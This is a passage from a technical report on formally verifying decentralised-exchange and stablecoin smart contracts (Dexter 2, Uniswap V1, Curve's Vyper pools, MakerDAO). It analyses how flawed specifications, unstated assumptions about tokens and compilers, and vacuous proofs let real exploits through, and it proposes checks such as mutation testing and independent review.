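A team led by Nomadic Labs rewrote the contract as Dexter 2, which keeps depositors' shares in a separate contract. A simplified version of Dexter 2 became part of Tezos itself. According to Tezos' *Liquidity Baking*, that version went live with the Granada upgrade, and Tezos creates a small amount of new tez in every block and adds it to the pool. The pool was likely to hold a lot of money, and several groups set out to verify the code.

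Nomadic Labs' *Progress report on the verification of Liquidity Baking smart contracts* (2021) opens with the admission that Dexter's specification was flawed. This time the company proved a functional specification and then went a step further. With X tez, T tokens and L shares before an operation, and X′, T′ and L′ after it, the additional property is

X · T / L² ≤ X′ · T′ / L′²

Dividing by the square of the number of shares accounts for withdrawals. Suppose a pool with 1,000 tez, 10,000 tokens and 100 shares pays out a depositor who has 10 shares, leaving 900 tez, 9,000 tokens and 90 shares. The product of tez and tokens falls from 10 million to 8.1 million, but its ratio to the square of the shares is 1,000 both before and after. If any operation lowers the ratio, value has left the pool at the depositors' expense. The requirement that the ratio never fall is a version of the share-value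 property that Balancer's specification lacked.

For each operation, Nomadic Labs first proved a statement about how that operation changes the product. It then proved that each statement implies the inequality above. Coq checked both steps, so readers don't have to take on trust that the functional specification is economically sound in this respect.

A related proof shows that the pool can never run out of tez or tokens. Running out of either would freeze some operations. The proof depends on a small first deposit that nobody can withdraw, because otherwise all the depositors might leave and bring L to zero. The verifiers wrote that condition into the formal proof.

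However, X and T in the inequality are the amounts that the contract *records*. In the sale of Dexter's own tokens above, the product of the tez held and the tokens recorded stayed at 10 million, and the number of shares did not change. Even the flawed contract could have been proved to satisfy this inequality. Ruling out that kind of flaw also requires a consistency property, that the exchange never records more tokens than it holds. The flawed contract would have violated this property because it recorded 20,000 tokens but held 10,000.

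Nomadic Labs included the consistency property, but Mi-Cho-Coq still could not handle calls between contracts, so the company tested the property with random sequences of calls. It also tested "no global gain", which means that if one account makes any series of calls while nobody else acts, it should not end up with more of one asset unless it has less of another. The test made 100 calls from each of 100 starting states and found no counterexample. In the old contract, a sale of Dexter's own tokens would have violated this property, since the caller gains tez and gives up nothing. But a random test would have found the violation only if it sometimes chose the exchange as the tokens' owner, and the test's writer might well have it choose only among customers.

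For these tests the engineers replaced the real token, which represents bitcoin, with a simpler contract, so the results depend on the real token behaving in the same way. Nomadic Labs' *Follow-up on the verification of Liquidity Baking smart contracts* (2021) reports that the company later also tested properties it had already proved in Coq. These tests are useful because a proof covers one version of the code, and the tests will run again if a later upgrade changes it.

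Runtime Verification took the steps in the opposite order. Its engineers first proved the economic properties on paper, assuming that each operation behaved as specified. They then used K to prove that assumption for the compiled code. Runtime Verification's *Dexter 2's Formal Verification* (2021) gives as its main result that the price of a share in tez and tokens never falls, and reports no bugs introduced by the compiler. The proof also places requirements on the token's contract, for example that nobody can change its code later.

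This division of labour is sensible because people can concentrate on the contract's purpose while the machine checks the many cases. Its weakness is that only people check the economic argument. Having two teams use different tools also protects against an error in either tool's definition of Michelson, but not against a property that both teams leave out.

### The ConCert studies

*Formalising Decentralised Exchanges in Coq* (Nielsen, Annenkov and Spitters, 2022) proves two properties of Dexter 2 that Nomadic Labs had only tested. The first is that the exchange's recorded tez balance equals its actual balance once all pending transfers are complete. The second is that the exchange and the separate share contract agree on the number of shares. The proofs use ConCert, a framework developed at Aarhus University that can follow calls from one contract to another.

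Proofs about several contracts at once quickly become unwieldy. The researchers first proved a general theorem that the calls one contract receives from another are exactly those the other sent. This let them prove a property of each contract separately and combine the results. They proved that the exchange's count of shares equals its starting count plus the net change specified in the calls it has sent to the share contract, which creates and destroys shares. They also proved that the share contract's total equals its own starting total plus the net change specified in the calls it has received from the exchange. If the starting amounts are equal and no calls are waiting, the two totals must be equal.

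| Property of Dexter 2 | Nomadic Labs | Nielsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations meet a functional specification | proved | proved, with small exceptions |
| The ratio X · T / L² never falls | proved | not covered |
| Recorded tez match tez held | tested | proved |
| Recorded shares match shares in existence | tested | proved |
| Recorded tokens never exceed tokens held | tested | not covered |

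The last row is the property that the 2021 flaw would have broken, and neither team had a machine-checked proof of it. Nielsen and colleagues left out the traded token because Dexter 2 has to work with many different ones. The rewrite avoids the old flaw, but the protection comes from its design and tests, not from a proof. Nielsen and colleagues' proofs also apply to a version of the contract that they wrote in Coq, which they call approximate but believe is faithful to the original. Deployable code can be generated from this version, but the original Dexter 2 code was written by hand.

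Formalizing the new English specification also revealed mistakes that would have led to vulnerabilities similar to those of the first Dexter. The developers confirmed that the specification was wrong. The code did not have these mistakes, so changing it to match the specification would have made it unsafe. Expert teams had produced both the specification and the code when the 2021 flaw was still recent.

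The other Aarhus study concerned a different bug in Dexter, which camlCase had fixed before release. *Finding Real-World Bugs in Smart Contract Interactions with Property-Based Testing* (Milo, 2020) first reported the study on 14 December 2020, two months before anyone disclosed the flaw in the choice of owner. Milo and colleagues tested the property that a trader never gains by splitting one trade into several. The testing tool found a counterexample in which a trader sold 14 tokens for 5 tez and then 16 tokens for another 5, when a single sale of all 30 would have paid 9. At that time, Tezos ran both sales before making either payment. Dexter updated its count of tokens after the first sale but not its count of tez, so it priced the second sale as if it had not yet spent any tez.

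The functional proof could not reveal this, because each sale was correct by itself. The test takes seconds, and a trader could have suggested the property. But the test would have missed the 2021 flaw, because a sale of Dexter's own tokens pays exactly the quoted price and splitting it brings no advantage. The researchers acknowledge that random testing can also miss a bug even when the property is right.

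### Deriving the specification from its purpose

Dexter's specifier could have started by asking whose money the exchange has, and when each person may take it. Two properties follow from that without any look at the code:

1. No operation lowers the ratio of (tez held × tokens held) to the square of the number of shares.
2. Nobody's tokens leave their account in a sale that they did not make.

The next step is to prove that the functional specification implies both properties. Consider the sale of a tokens for a payment of p tez. If the tokens belong to an outsider, the pool goes from X tez and T tokens to X − p tez and T + a tokens, and the formula sets p so that the product does not fall. If the tokens belong to Dexter itself, the pool goes to X − p tez and still holds T tokens, so the product falls whenever p is more than zero. The proof of the first property fails in this second case,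 which is the flaw in the specification.

Forbidding Dexter as the owner would make the first property hold, but not the second. With a leftover allowance, the exchange does receive the tokens, so the depositors lose nothing, but the tokens' owner has made no sale and gets no tez. Both properties hold if the owner must be the caller, as long as Dexter never calls its own sale operation. The owner field can then be removed. After the disclosure, Nomadic Labs also concluded that the field was unnecessary and that the caller was its only safe value.

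None of this requires reading Michelson. Once Coq has established that the code meets the functional specification, anything that follows from the specification also holds for the code:

code → functional specification → economic properties

Nomadic Labs had pointed out this advantage in 2020, and had left the second arrow for later.

Deriving the economic properties independently matters because someone who starts from the list of inputs will find an owner there and check that the code handles it as described, while someone who starts from the depositors' interests won't expect an owner and will ask what it is for. At Dexter, camlCase wrote the code and helped write the specification, so the separation between teams was weakest where the mistake entered. Nielsen and colleagues recommend writing the specification alongside its formalization, but not leaving specification, code and verification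 to the same team.

Economic properties are themselves a specification and may also be wrong. Whether the first property catches the flaw depends on a single word, "recorded" or "held". Still, two sentences are much easier to judge than 775 lines of Coq, and depositors can judge them as well as engineers can. *Validity, Liquidity, and Fidelity*, by Ferariu, Wadler and Melkonian, notes that there is no agreed list of properties to start a specification from, and proposes three general ones. *Correct and Computable Specifications in Lean*, an Ethereum Foundation talk by Sorensen (2026), still lists "Can we trust your spec?" among the common objections to formal verification.

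Some researchers, including Dessalvi and colleagues, prefer to prove economic properties about a simpler model of the exchange. *Formalizing Automated Market Makers in the Lean 4 Theorem Prover* (2024) argues that such a model is better suited than the ConCert proofs to questions about users' gains and the equilibria between their strategies. But Dexter would have appeared safe in a model where every sale brings in new tokens, so someone also has to prove that the functional specification behaves like the model, including when the buyer and the owner of the tokens are the same.

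## Stating what the proof assumes: Uniswap V1

Nomadic Labs could not prove what a token's contract would do when Dexter called it. Runtime Verification had the same problem in its 2018 work on the first version of Uniswap, and assumed that the traded token was well behaved. That assumption was false for imBTC, a token that represents bitcoin. In April 2020 an attacker took about $300,000 from Uniswap's imBTC pool by exploiting a weakness that auditors had described 16 months earlier.

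### What Runtime Verification checked

Each V1 exchange trades ether against one token, using the constant-product formula and a 0.3% fee. Runtime Verification wrote the formula down as a mathematical model and compared it with the code, which has only whole numbers. Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson (2020), in *Uniswap v2 Core*, the white paper for the next version, give the condition that V1 enforces on a trade. If the reserves are x₀ and y₀ before the trade and x₁ and y₁ after it, and the trader pays in x_in, then

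(x₁ − 0.003 · x_in) · y₁ ≥ x₀ · y₀

Code that uses whole numbers satisfies this only if it rounds in the right direction. Suppose, ignoring the fee, that a pool has 1,000 units of each asset and a trader pays in 100. The exact payout is 90.9 units. Paying out 90 raises the product from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000, but paying out 91 lowers it to 999,900. A trader who instead asks for exactly 90 units owes 98.9, so the pool must charge 99. V1 therefore rounds in the pool's favour, as Balancer's conversion step should have done.

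Runtime Verification also checked the contract itself with KEVM. *Formal Verification and Incentive Simulation as Necessary Complements in Smart Contract Security* (Erins, 2019) names four functions: one for deposits, one for withdrawals and two for buying tokens with ether. Uniswap's documentation page *Pool Liquidity* calls the work a "lightweight formal verification", but that sentence doesn't state the properties or the assumption about the token.

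Erins's list does not include the functions for selling tokens for ether, and OpenZeppelin later demonstrated the weakness in one of them. If the list is complete, the proofs did not cover that function. But covering it under the same assumption would not have revealed the weakness, because the function is correct for a well-behaved token.

### What "well-behaved" has to mean

Most tokens on Ethereum follow ERC-20, a standard that fixes which functions a token contract offers. Two tokens can offer the same functions and still run very different code inside them. For V1, good behaviour includes at least these conditions:

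| Condition on the token | What can happen in V1 if it is false |
|---|---|
| A transfer reports success or failure | Trades fail, but nobody loses money |
| A transfer moves exactly the amount requested | The pool receives less than it paid for |
| Nobody can take the exchange's tokens without its permission | Depositors lose their tokens |
| A transfer finishes before anyone can call the exchange again | The exchange trades at a wrong price |

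Adams and colleagues report that popular tokens such as Tether violated the condition in the top row, and that V1 treated the missing return value as a failed transfer. They also state that V1 assumes the condition in the bottom row, which ERC-777 tokens can violate. When an ERC-777 token makes a transfer, it calls the contracts of the sender and the recipient. Those contracts can run any code, including a new call to the exchange, which is how reentrancy arises.

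This assumption matters because V1 pays a seller the ether before it collects the tokens. Take the pool from the start of the report, with 10 ether, 1,000 tokens and no fee. Somebody who sells 250 tokens twice should receive 2 ether and then 1.33, which keeps the product of the ether and token balances at 10,000. If the second sale begins after the first 2 ether have left but before the first 250 tokens have arrived, the exchange calculates the price from 8 ether and 1,000 tokens, and pays 1.6 ether instead of 1.33. After both sales the pool has 6.4 ether and 1,500 tokens, a product of only 9,600.

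By itself, the second sale satisfies the property that the product never falls, because the product is 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 before the sale and 6.4 × 1,250 = 8,000 after it. The property fails for the first sale, because its proof assumes that the reserves stay the same while the token's contract is running, which is guaranteed only if the token is well behaved.

OpenZeppelin's *Exploiting an ERC777-token Uniswap Exchange* (2019) demonstrated the effect on a test exchange with 30 ether and 5,000 tokens. A seller of 7,000 tokens would normally receive about 17.5 ether. Reentrancy raised this to 22.3 ether, roughly 28% more.

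### Sixteen months of warnings

The audit firm ConsenSys Diligence reviewed V1 in December 2018. According to Erins, the auditors asked what would happen if the assumption in the earlier proof were false. DeFi Rate's *imBTC Uniswap Pool Drained For ~$300k In ETH* quotes them as saying that, with a token that allows such calls, "all the liquidity funds might be stolen". The security firm Zealynx reports that they rated this "Major". They were also somewhat reassured by the $300,000 already in V1, which served as a reward for anyone who could break it. But that reward could only help reveal problems with the tokens people were trading at the time.

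OpenZeppelin published its demonstration in mid-2019, noting that Uniswap had already acknowledged the problem. In March 2020, Adams and colleagues published a white paper that identified ERC-777 as a violation of V1's assumption. The attack on the imBTC pool followed on 18 April. A day later, a similar attack took about $25 million from Lendf.Me, a lending platform that also accepted imBTC.

*Uniswap and Lendf.me hacked, attacker stole $25 million worth of cryptocurrency* (Paganini, 2020) gives estimates of the Uniswap loss ranging from $300,000 to $1.1 million. It also quotes the security firm PeckShield, which put the pool's ether at about 1,278. Ether traded at roughly $180 that day, so this was worth about $230,000. A constant-product pool normally holds equal values of its two assets, so the whole pool was probably worth around $460,000. The highest estimate therefore looks wrong, and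 $300,000 is plausible if it includes some imBTC. The developer Julien Bouteloup counted both assets in a post quoted in Bitcoinist's *A DeFi Protocol Was Just Hacked for Over $300,000 in Ethereum, Bitcoin* (2020). Three days after the Uniswap attack, The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020) reported that the attackers had returned the money from both thefts.

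By then the assumption was public, but it was nobody's job to make sure it held. Uniswap's developers had made V1 impossible to upgrade, and anyone could open an exchange for any token. DeFi Rate notes that Uniswap had said it did not support ERC-777, but that its website did not mention this, so the responsibility fell on whoever created a pool. Depositors could hardly check for themselves, because Etherscan, a site for inspecting Ethereum contracts, labelled ERC-777 tokens as ERC-20, as The Block pointed out. Tokenlon, which issued imBTC, said that it knew of no security flaw in ERC-777 and blamed the combination with Uniswap and Lendf.Me. This explanation is fair, but it leaves open who should have prevented the combination.

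### Ways to treat outside code

The simplest way to handle outside code in a proof is to assume it is honest, but the arithmetic can still be slow. Erins describes how engineers used an SMT solver to find valid transactions for a V1 exchange modified to track token balances itself instead of calling the token. On a 2013 laptop, the solver still took 7 hours for a withdrawal and 8 hours for a purchase. Multiplying two of Ethereum's 256-bit numbers requires on the order of 65,000 yes-or-no variables, and a withdrawal involves four multiplications. Making the solver also search for a harmful token would add many more cases, which is why Erins thinks it impractical to find this attack automatically.

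At the other extreme, a prover can assume that outside code can do anything. After every outside call, it discards whatever it had established about the contract's data. A proof that succeeds this way is very strong, but many correct contracts fail verification. The prover may report that an auction's beneficiary changed during a payment, even though no function in the contract can change it. An engineer has to examine each false alarm.

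2VYPER, a verification tool for contracts in the Vyper language, reduces the false alarms without trusting the outside code. Bräm, Eilers and colleagues (2021), in *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification*, base it on the fact that only a contract's own functions can change its stored data. Whatever an outsider does, the effect on the contract's data is that of some series of calls to those functions. The engineer writes down limits on what such a series can do, and the tool checks them. Two kinds of limit are particularly useful:

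- A *transitive segment constraint* holds across every stretch of code between outside calls, and therefore across any series of stretches. In the paper's auction example, one such constraint is that an auction that has ended stays ended.
- A *function constraint* holds between the start and end of every function but may fail partway through. It suits a lock, a stored flag that a function sets before an outside call and clears afterwards. The constraint is that a function changes nothing if the flag is already set when it starts.

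V1 has no lock, so an engineer could not prove the function constraint for it. The prover would have to allow for other trades during the token's transfer, and would correctly warn that the product might fall. Uniswap V2 has a lock, and once an engineer proves the function constraint, the prover can rule out changes to V2's own records during an outside call.

The token balances are harder, because the token's contract stores them and its code can change them. Bräm and colleagues require conditions of the token and verify that it meets them. One condition is that only the holder can reduce their balance. It applies to every function in the token's contract, including those the exchange never uses. A real ERC-20 specification needs an exception for approved spending, or ordinary tokens would fail it. Bräm and colleagues also describe a harmful token that meets the condition. During a transfer,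 it sets a balance to zero, calls another contract, and only then restores the right amount. Their method therefore adds checks for what other contracts can observe before a transfer is finished.

Some provers instead check whether every result with a callback could also occur without one. V1 with an ERC-777 token would fail this test, since no way of selling 500 tokens without a callback yields 3.6 ether in the example. But the test also rejects contracts that use callbacks on purpose, and Bräm and colleagues report that these are increasingly common.

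| Treatment | Effort | False alarms | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that tokens are honest | Lowest | Few | Every token that anyone adds |
| Allow outside code to do anything | High, because engineers must write constraints such as 2VYPER's | Many without good constraints | Nothing about the outside code |
| Require conditions and verify each token | Repeated for each token | Some harmless tokens fail | That nobody admits an unverified token |
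| Enforce conditions in the exchange's code | A design change before release | Few | Conditions the code cannot check |

V2 takes the approach in the bottom row. Besides using the lock, it compares its current token balance with the last recorded one to measure what a trader has paid, and then checks the product. It therefore no longer depends on a transfer delivering the amount requested. It still depends on the token's contract reporting balances correctly, which no lock in the exchange can ensure.

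### A lock that the compiler disabled

Uniswap's developers wrote V1 in Vyper. The developers of several pools on Curve, another exchange, also used Vyper, but they did include locks against reentrancy. On 30 July 2023 attackers used reentrancy to drain those pools anyway, because the compiler had translated the locks incorrectly.

A Vyper programmer can put a lock with the same name on several functions, which should prevent anyone from entering one while another is running. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-39363*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, compiler versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 gave each function a separate lock regardless of the name. An outsider still could not re-enter the same function, but could enter a different one. Chen's *Vyper hack timeline* reports that investigators found the cause by examining a pool's compiled code, in which the deposit and withdrawal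 functions checked different flags.

The first pool, which belonged to the lending project JPEG'd, lost 6,107 ether, or about $11.4 million, according to CertiK. Chen puts the loss at $11 million. Attackers drained three more pools that day, though Chen notes that somebody later returned part of the money. Chen, who took part in the rescue attempt, estimates that another half hour could have saved $18 million.

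This was a failure of the trusted base, not of a specification. If a specification had forbidden deposits during an unfinished withdrawal, a proof about the source code, such as 2VYPER produces, could have succeeded, because the source met that requirement. The compiled code violated it, so a prover that works on compiled code, such as KEVM or Certora's, could have found a counterexample.

*Vyper Security Review* (Marx and Proebsting, 2019), written for ConsenSys Diligence, gave general warnings about an earlier version of Vyper's compiler. The language had no complete specification, so no one could know whether the compiler was correct, and one part of the compiler was too large and complex to audit with confidence. In one test program, a function that should have returned 123 returned 384. The review predates the faulty versions, so it could not have caught the error in the locks.

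After the losses, some people called for formal verification of the compiler. Chen disagrees and argues that a simple test could have caught the error. That seems right, since the test only has to enter one locked function from another and confirm that the call fails. Vyper's developers had fixed the error in November 2021, 20 months before the attack. But according to Vyper's post-mortem, they did not realize what the error meant for existing contracts and did not notify the affected projects. Fixing the compiler does not change contracts that are already running, so the Curve pools continued to use the incorrectly compiled code.

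### Giving each assumption an owner

A team that publishes a proof should list its assumptions beside the result, specifically enough for somebody to check them. An engineer can quickly test whether imBTC meets the condition "no token transfer can lead to a call back into the exchange", but "the token is well behaved" is too vague to test. In an audit of a later exchange, OpenZeppelin (2024) is more useful, stating that the contracts do not support non-standard or malicious tokens and that such tokens will create vulnerabilities in any pool that uses them.

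Each assumption also needs somebody to keep it true, and an occasion for checking it. For an exchange like Uniswap, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Who keeps it true | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can re-enter the exchange during a trade | The exchange's developers, with a lock | Before release, on the compiled code |
| The token's contract reports balances truthfully | The person who opens the pool | Before accepting deposits, and after any change to the token's code |
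| The compiler translates locks correctly | The exchange's developers | Before release, and whenever someone reports an error in that compiler version |

Developers should usually replace an assumption with a lock or another check in the code where they can, because the check doesn't rely on people paying attention. But a lock on one contract may not protect others that depend on the same data. OpenZeppelin (2026) lists a reentrancy attack across several contracts of the exchange GMX among the notable exploits of 2025.

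If nobody can change a contract, the check has to lead to a warning. Uniswap could have shown one on its website to anyone depositing in the imBTC pool. With a public record of each pool's compiler version, Vyper's developers could have found the pools at risk after fixing the compiler and told depositors to withdraw.

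## Testing the specification: MakerDAO and empty proofs

For about four years, the engineers behind the token DAI took for granted a property that nobody had proved. When they tried to prove it in 2022, the prover found a counterexample. Nobody lost money, but audits, tests and an earlier set of proofs about the same contract had all failed to show that the property was false.

### The Fundamental Equation of DAI

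DAI is a token meant to be worth one US dollar, and MakerDAO is the organization that manages it. To create DAI, a borrower locks collateral such as ether in a vault, receives new DAI and must repay it with a fee. *When Invariants Aren't*, by Barry and Kirstein, reports that about $6.5 billion of DAI existed in May 2022, backed by about $10 billion of collateral. Barry worked for MakerDAO and Kirstein for Certora.

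Some debt has no vault behind it, for example when a sale of collateral raises too little to repay a loan. This unbacked debt is the responsibility of people who hold MKR, the token that carries votes in MakerDAO. Every unit of DAI should match a unit of one kind of debt or the other:

total DAI = vault debt + unbacked debt

MakerDAO calls this the Fundamental Equation of DAI. If the left side were larger, some DAI would have no debt behind it. If the right side were larger, borrowers and MKR holders would together owe more DAI than exists.

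The contract that keeps the accounts cannot update every vault each time fees accrue, because that would take too much computation. It records a *normalized* debt for each vault and a single rate for each type of collateral, and the actual debt is the product of the two. With a fee of 5% a year, the rate after two years is 1.05² = 1.1025. Somebody who then borrows 110.25 DAI gets a normalized debt of 100. A year later the rate is about 1.1576 and the debt is 115.76 DAI, although the vault's own record still reads 100. In these terms the equation becomes

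total DAI = unbacked debt + Σ Aᵢ · rᵢ

where Aᵢ is all the normalized debt for collateral type i and rᵢ is that type's rate.

### What the earlier proofs covered

When MakerDAO released the code in 2018, its chief technology officer, Milenius, called it the first major blockchain application to be formally verified. At that point the proofs covered the core accounting contract.

The proofs used the K framework and covered each function separately. DappHub's *k-dss*, the public collection of these specifications, contains two claims for each function. The first is that if certain conditions hold, the function succeeds and changes the stored data in a stated way. The second is that if any condition fails, the function reverts, undoing everything it has done. The example in the documentation is a function that cancels DAI against unbacked debt. If the caller has permission and no number goes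 out of range, the function subtracts an amount d from one account's DAI, one account's unbacked debt, total DAI and total unbacked debt.

Both sides of the equation fall by d, so this function preserves it. The K claims do not include the equation, so a reader has to do that subtraction. Proving the equation for the whole system requires the same check for every function that changes any of its terms, and a proof that it holds at the start. Dexter's functional specification had left the same kind of step undone.

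The step fails for the function that initializes a new type of collateral. This function requires the type's rate to be zero and sets it to one. If the type has normalized debt A, vault debt rises from A × 0 to A × 1 while total DAI stays the same, so the equation holds only if A is zero. One would expect A to be zero for a collateral type that nobody has used yet, but the function does not check this.

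### The counterexample

In 2022 MakerDAO was adapting its contracts for other blockchains. Its engineers wrote the equation as an invariant for Certora's prover, which then checked it against every function of the contract. The prover reported a violation in the initialization function. With 100 units of normalized debt and no unbacked debt, it works like this:

| | Normalized debt | Rate | Vault debt | Total DAI |
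|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has borrowed 100 DAI | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Governance lowers the rate to zero | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance initializes the collateral type again | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The function that changes the rate adjusts total DAI by the same amount as vault debt, so the equation still holds in the middle row. Initializing the type again adds 100 to vault debt without changing total DAI.

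The prover produced only the last step. Its starting state, a collateral type with loans and a rate of zero, looks like one of the impossible states that often appear in provers' output, because nobody can borrow while the rate is zero. An engineer in a hurry might have added the assumption "if the rate is zero, there is no normalized debt". The proof would then have succeeded without revealing the problem.

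MakerDAO's engineers instead asked whether the contract could reach that state, and they knew the code well enough to see quickly that it could. Barry and Kirstein add that an attempt to prove the state unreachable would have failed. It was therefore safe to test the tempting assumption as an invariant, since the prover would have refuted it, but not to rely on it without proof.

Their specification was also incomplete. For example, it did not establish that the stored total of DAI equals the sum of all balances. Proving the equation would have required this property, but one real violation was enough to disprove it.

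Only governance, which acts through votes by MKR holders, and contracts it trusts can call the two functions involved. If governance called them, borrowers would owe more DAI than exists, which might push DAI's price above a dollar and make loans hard to repay. But governance can already do far worse damage in other ways. MakerDAO therefore delays governance decisions so that users can leave before a harmful one takes effect, and a minority of MKR holders can trigger an orderly shutdown. The flaw gave outsiders no access to anybody's funds. Barry and Kirstein said versions for other blockchains would include a fix.

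### The auction flaw of 2019

Three years earlier, as MakerDAO prepared to launch the system, a researcher had found a much more dangerous gap. The researcher reported it on 28 August 2019 through the bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. CoinDesk's *MakerDAO Bounty Program Catches 'Critical' Bug Before Launch* reported that more than 10% of the collateral was at risk, while the researcher thought an attacker could take all of it. MakerDAO paid a $50,000 reward and had patched the code by 26 September. The system did not launch until November, so no user's money was exposed.

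The system auctions a borrower's collateral when a loan becomes unsafe. Anyone could start one of these auctions and record a bid that nobody had paid. According to the researcher's disclosure, quoted in The Next Web's *MakerDAO bug could’ve let hackers steal Ethereum powering its DAI stablecoin* (2019), the emergency shutdown contract treated the recorded bid as valid.

MakerDAO had been verifying both contracts. MakerDAO's *MCD Bug Bounty Announcement and Security Roadmap Update* (2019), published five weeks before the report, describes the verification of the auction contracts and the shutdown module as "largely completed". It does not list the functions that remained, so it does not establish that anyone had finished a proof for the function that starts a collateral auction.

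The missing property was that only certain trusted contracts should be able to start an auction, as Wu and Jiang (2019) explain in *Smart Contract Audit Report*, written for the security firm PeckShield. The system enforced this in auctions for covering bad debt, but not in its other two types, for collateral and for surplus DAI.

Such a property was easy to express in K. The specification of the function that cancels debt includes a line requiring the caller to have permission. With a matching line in the specification of the collateral auction, the proof would have failed, because the code accepted callers without permission. If the specifier had described the code as written, the specification would have omitted the permission check just as the code did, and the proof would have succeeded.

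MakerDAO had warned in July that its proofs did not protect against logical errors and could not cover more than a single transaction. Logical error is the better explanation here, since the researcher thought the theft might fit into one transaction. In October, MakerDAO's *MCD Security Roadmap Update* (2019) attributed the problem to an unwanted interaction between the auctions and the shutdown module.

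MakerDAO's division of the work may also have made the gap harder to see. Its *MCD Security Audit*, a brief for auditors, asked them to take a higher-level view and assume that each function behaved as the K specification described. That saves auditors from repeating the prover's work, but a permission missing from the specification becomes easy for everyone to overlook. PeckShield's auditors found the flaw, although MakerDAO says the bounty programme had already found it. Trail of Bits' *MC Dai* (2019) lists 14 issues from 13 weeks of work, and none of the issues' titles mentions who may start an auction. One of the issues was that the K specifications were out of sync with the rest of the code.

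Runtime Verification then built a model of the whole system in K, with properties that span several contracts. MakerDAO reports that the firm reproduced the known flaws as tests, to see whether the model would reveal similar ones, and added a tool that checks the properties against randomly generated sequences of transactions. A copy of the project's instructions at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes a test named after the researcher and the auction flaw. Old bugs make good tests because the specification must reject them.

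### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

In the auction flaw, the specification lacked a property. Sometimes the prover accepts a property, but the proof is vacuous because the property or the assumptions don't meaningfully constrain the code. Vacuous proofs have three common causes.

- **Contradictory assumptions.** No number is both below zero and above zero. If a specification assumes that x is both, no state satisfies it, so the prover can never find a counterexample to anything.
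- **Unreachable conditions.** *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying computer chips, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies this.
- **Properties that demand nothing.** "No balance is negative" holds for any Solidity contract that stores balances as unsigned integers, because that type of number has no negative values.

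CertiK describes a contract, written in the smart contract language Move for the Aptos blockchain, in which a single wrong value made every property provable. One function set up a new coin and stored the owner's permission to mint more of it. CertiK's engineers specified that the owner has this permission after the function succeeds, and the Move Prover confirmed this in about a second.

To double-check, the engineers deliberately changed the code to destroy the permission instead of storing it. The prover accepted the broken version too. They then replaced the property with "false", which no program can satisfy, and the prover accepted that as well.

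The prover was working correctly. The setup function called an Aptos library function that checks whether the caller's address matches the address that owns the coin. The prover could not yet express how the library looks up the owner's address, so someone at Aptos had written a placeholder into the library's specification that always set it to zero. Because the caller's address was not zero, the prover concluded that the check always fails and the setup function never succeeds. Any claim about the state after the function succeeds is then true, because it never succeeds.

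CertiK made the proof meaningful by removing the placeholder assumption. The library could then return any address, including the right one. Aptos later corrected the specification.

It is hard to say how often proofs about smart contracts are vacuous. One of the few counts comes from industrial control programs, where *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) checked 207 properties and found two vacuous. One concerned a fault signal that the program never reached, and the other a pump that never ran. Both properties were sensible, and the check had found something odd about the programs.

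### Four checks on a specification

An engineer can test a specification before trusting a proof based on it. The order matters because a problem found early can make later results meaningless.

The simplest check is whether the assumptions can all be true together. The engineer has the prover try to prove "false" under the same assumptions, and if it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. The Move Prover has an option that looks for contradictions, but it found CertiK's problem only with a further option that counts a function that always fails as a contradiction. CertiK now uses both routinely and warns that they still miss some cases. Certora's prover has a similar "sanity" warning, which MakerDAO's engineers avoided by excluding a function that always reverts. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies a similar check to AI-written mathematics, replacing a theorem's conclusion with an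 arbitrary statement and testing whether the proof still works.

The engineer next checks reachability, because the interesting part of a property may never apply even if the assumptions are consistent. For a property about transfers between different accounts, the engineer has the prover produce one example of such a transfer that succeeds, and reads it. Designers of hardware and other systems have long had automatic tools for this, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that the check is now standard in commercial model checkers, programs that explore a system's possible states. Engineers should also look for assumptions that exclude too much, as an assumption of sensible reserves would have done at Balancer.

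The third check is to break the code deliberately, as CertiK did. Programmers call this mutation testing and have long used it to judge test suites. They make slightly altered copies of the code, called mutants, and see whether the tests fail. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Solidity Smart Contracts* (2025) describes several tools for this, including SuMo, which makes 25 kinds of change specific to Solidity and 19 traditional ones. To judge a specification, the engineer runs the prover on each mutant instead. A mutant that still passes reveals behaviour that the specification does not constrain.

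The token transfer from the start of the report illustrates this. One specification contains only the invariant that the balances add up to the total supply. The other contains the four properties that the flawed code satisfied, which cover transfers between different accounts, other people's balances, insufficient funds and the recorded supply.

| Mutant of the transfer function | The invariant about the sum | The four other properties |
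|---|---|---|
| The recipient gets nothing | rejected | rejected |
| The tokens go to the wrong account | accepted | rejected |
| A self-transfer creates new tokens | rejected | accepted |

Each specification misses one mutant, but together they reject all three. Some mutants survive because they behave the same as the original contract. In recent versions of Solidity, a transfer fails anyway if it subtracts more than the balance holds, so deleting the separate check for sufficient funds may change nothing. A person has to identify and exclude these mutants before the share of rejected mutants is a useful measure.

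Mutation testing could have exposed the gap in Balancer's 2022 specification even if nobody had thought about rounding. If a mutant had let traders take assets out of the pool for free, the balance and minting properties would still have held. That result would have shown that no property in the specification checked the price of a trade.

Mutation testing would have done little for Dexter, whose functional specification described an unsafe exchange but would have scored very well because it would have rejected almost any mutant. A mutant also cannot delete a check that was never in the code, such as the one missing from MakerDAO's collateral auction. A high score means that the specification precisely describes what the code does, but the code may still do the wrong thing.

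Recent research extends these methods. *MutDafny* (2025) uses mutation to assess specifications written in Dafny. *claimcheck* (2026) addresses how to measure whether a specification matches what people meant, a problem that mutation leaves open.

For now, the main way to answer that question is the last check, a review by somebody who did not write the specification. CertiK recommends using an engineer experienced in writing specifications and including in the review what the proof assumes about other people's code. The placeholder that spoiled its proof was in another team's library, marked as temporary. CertiK's example of a more ordinary mistake is a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in order. A program could meet that specification while replacing some of the items, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

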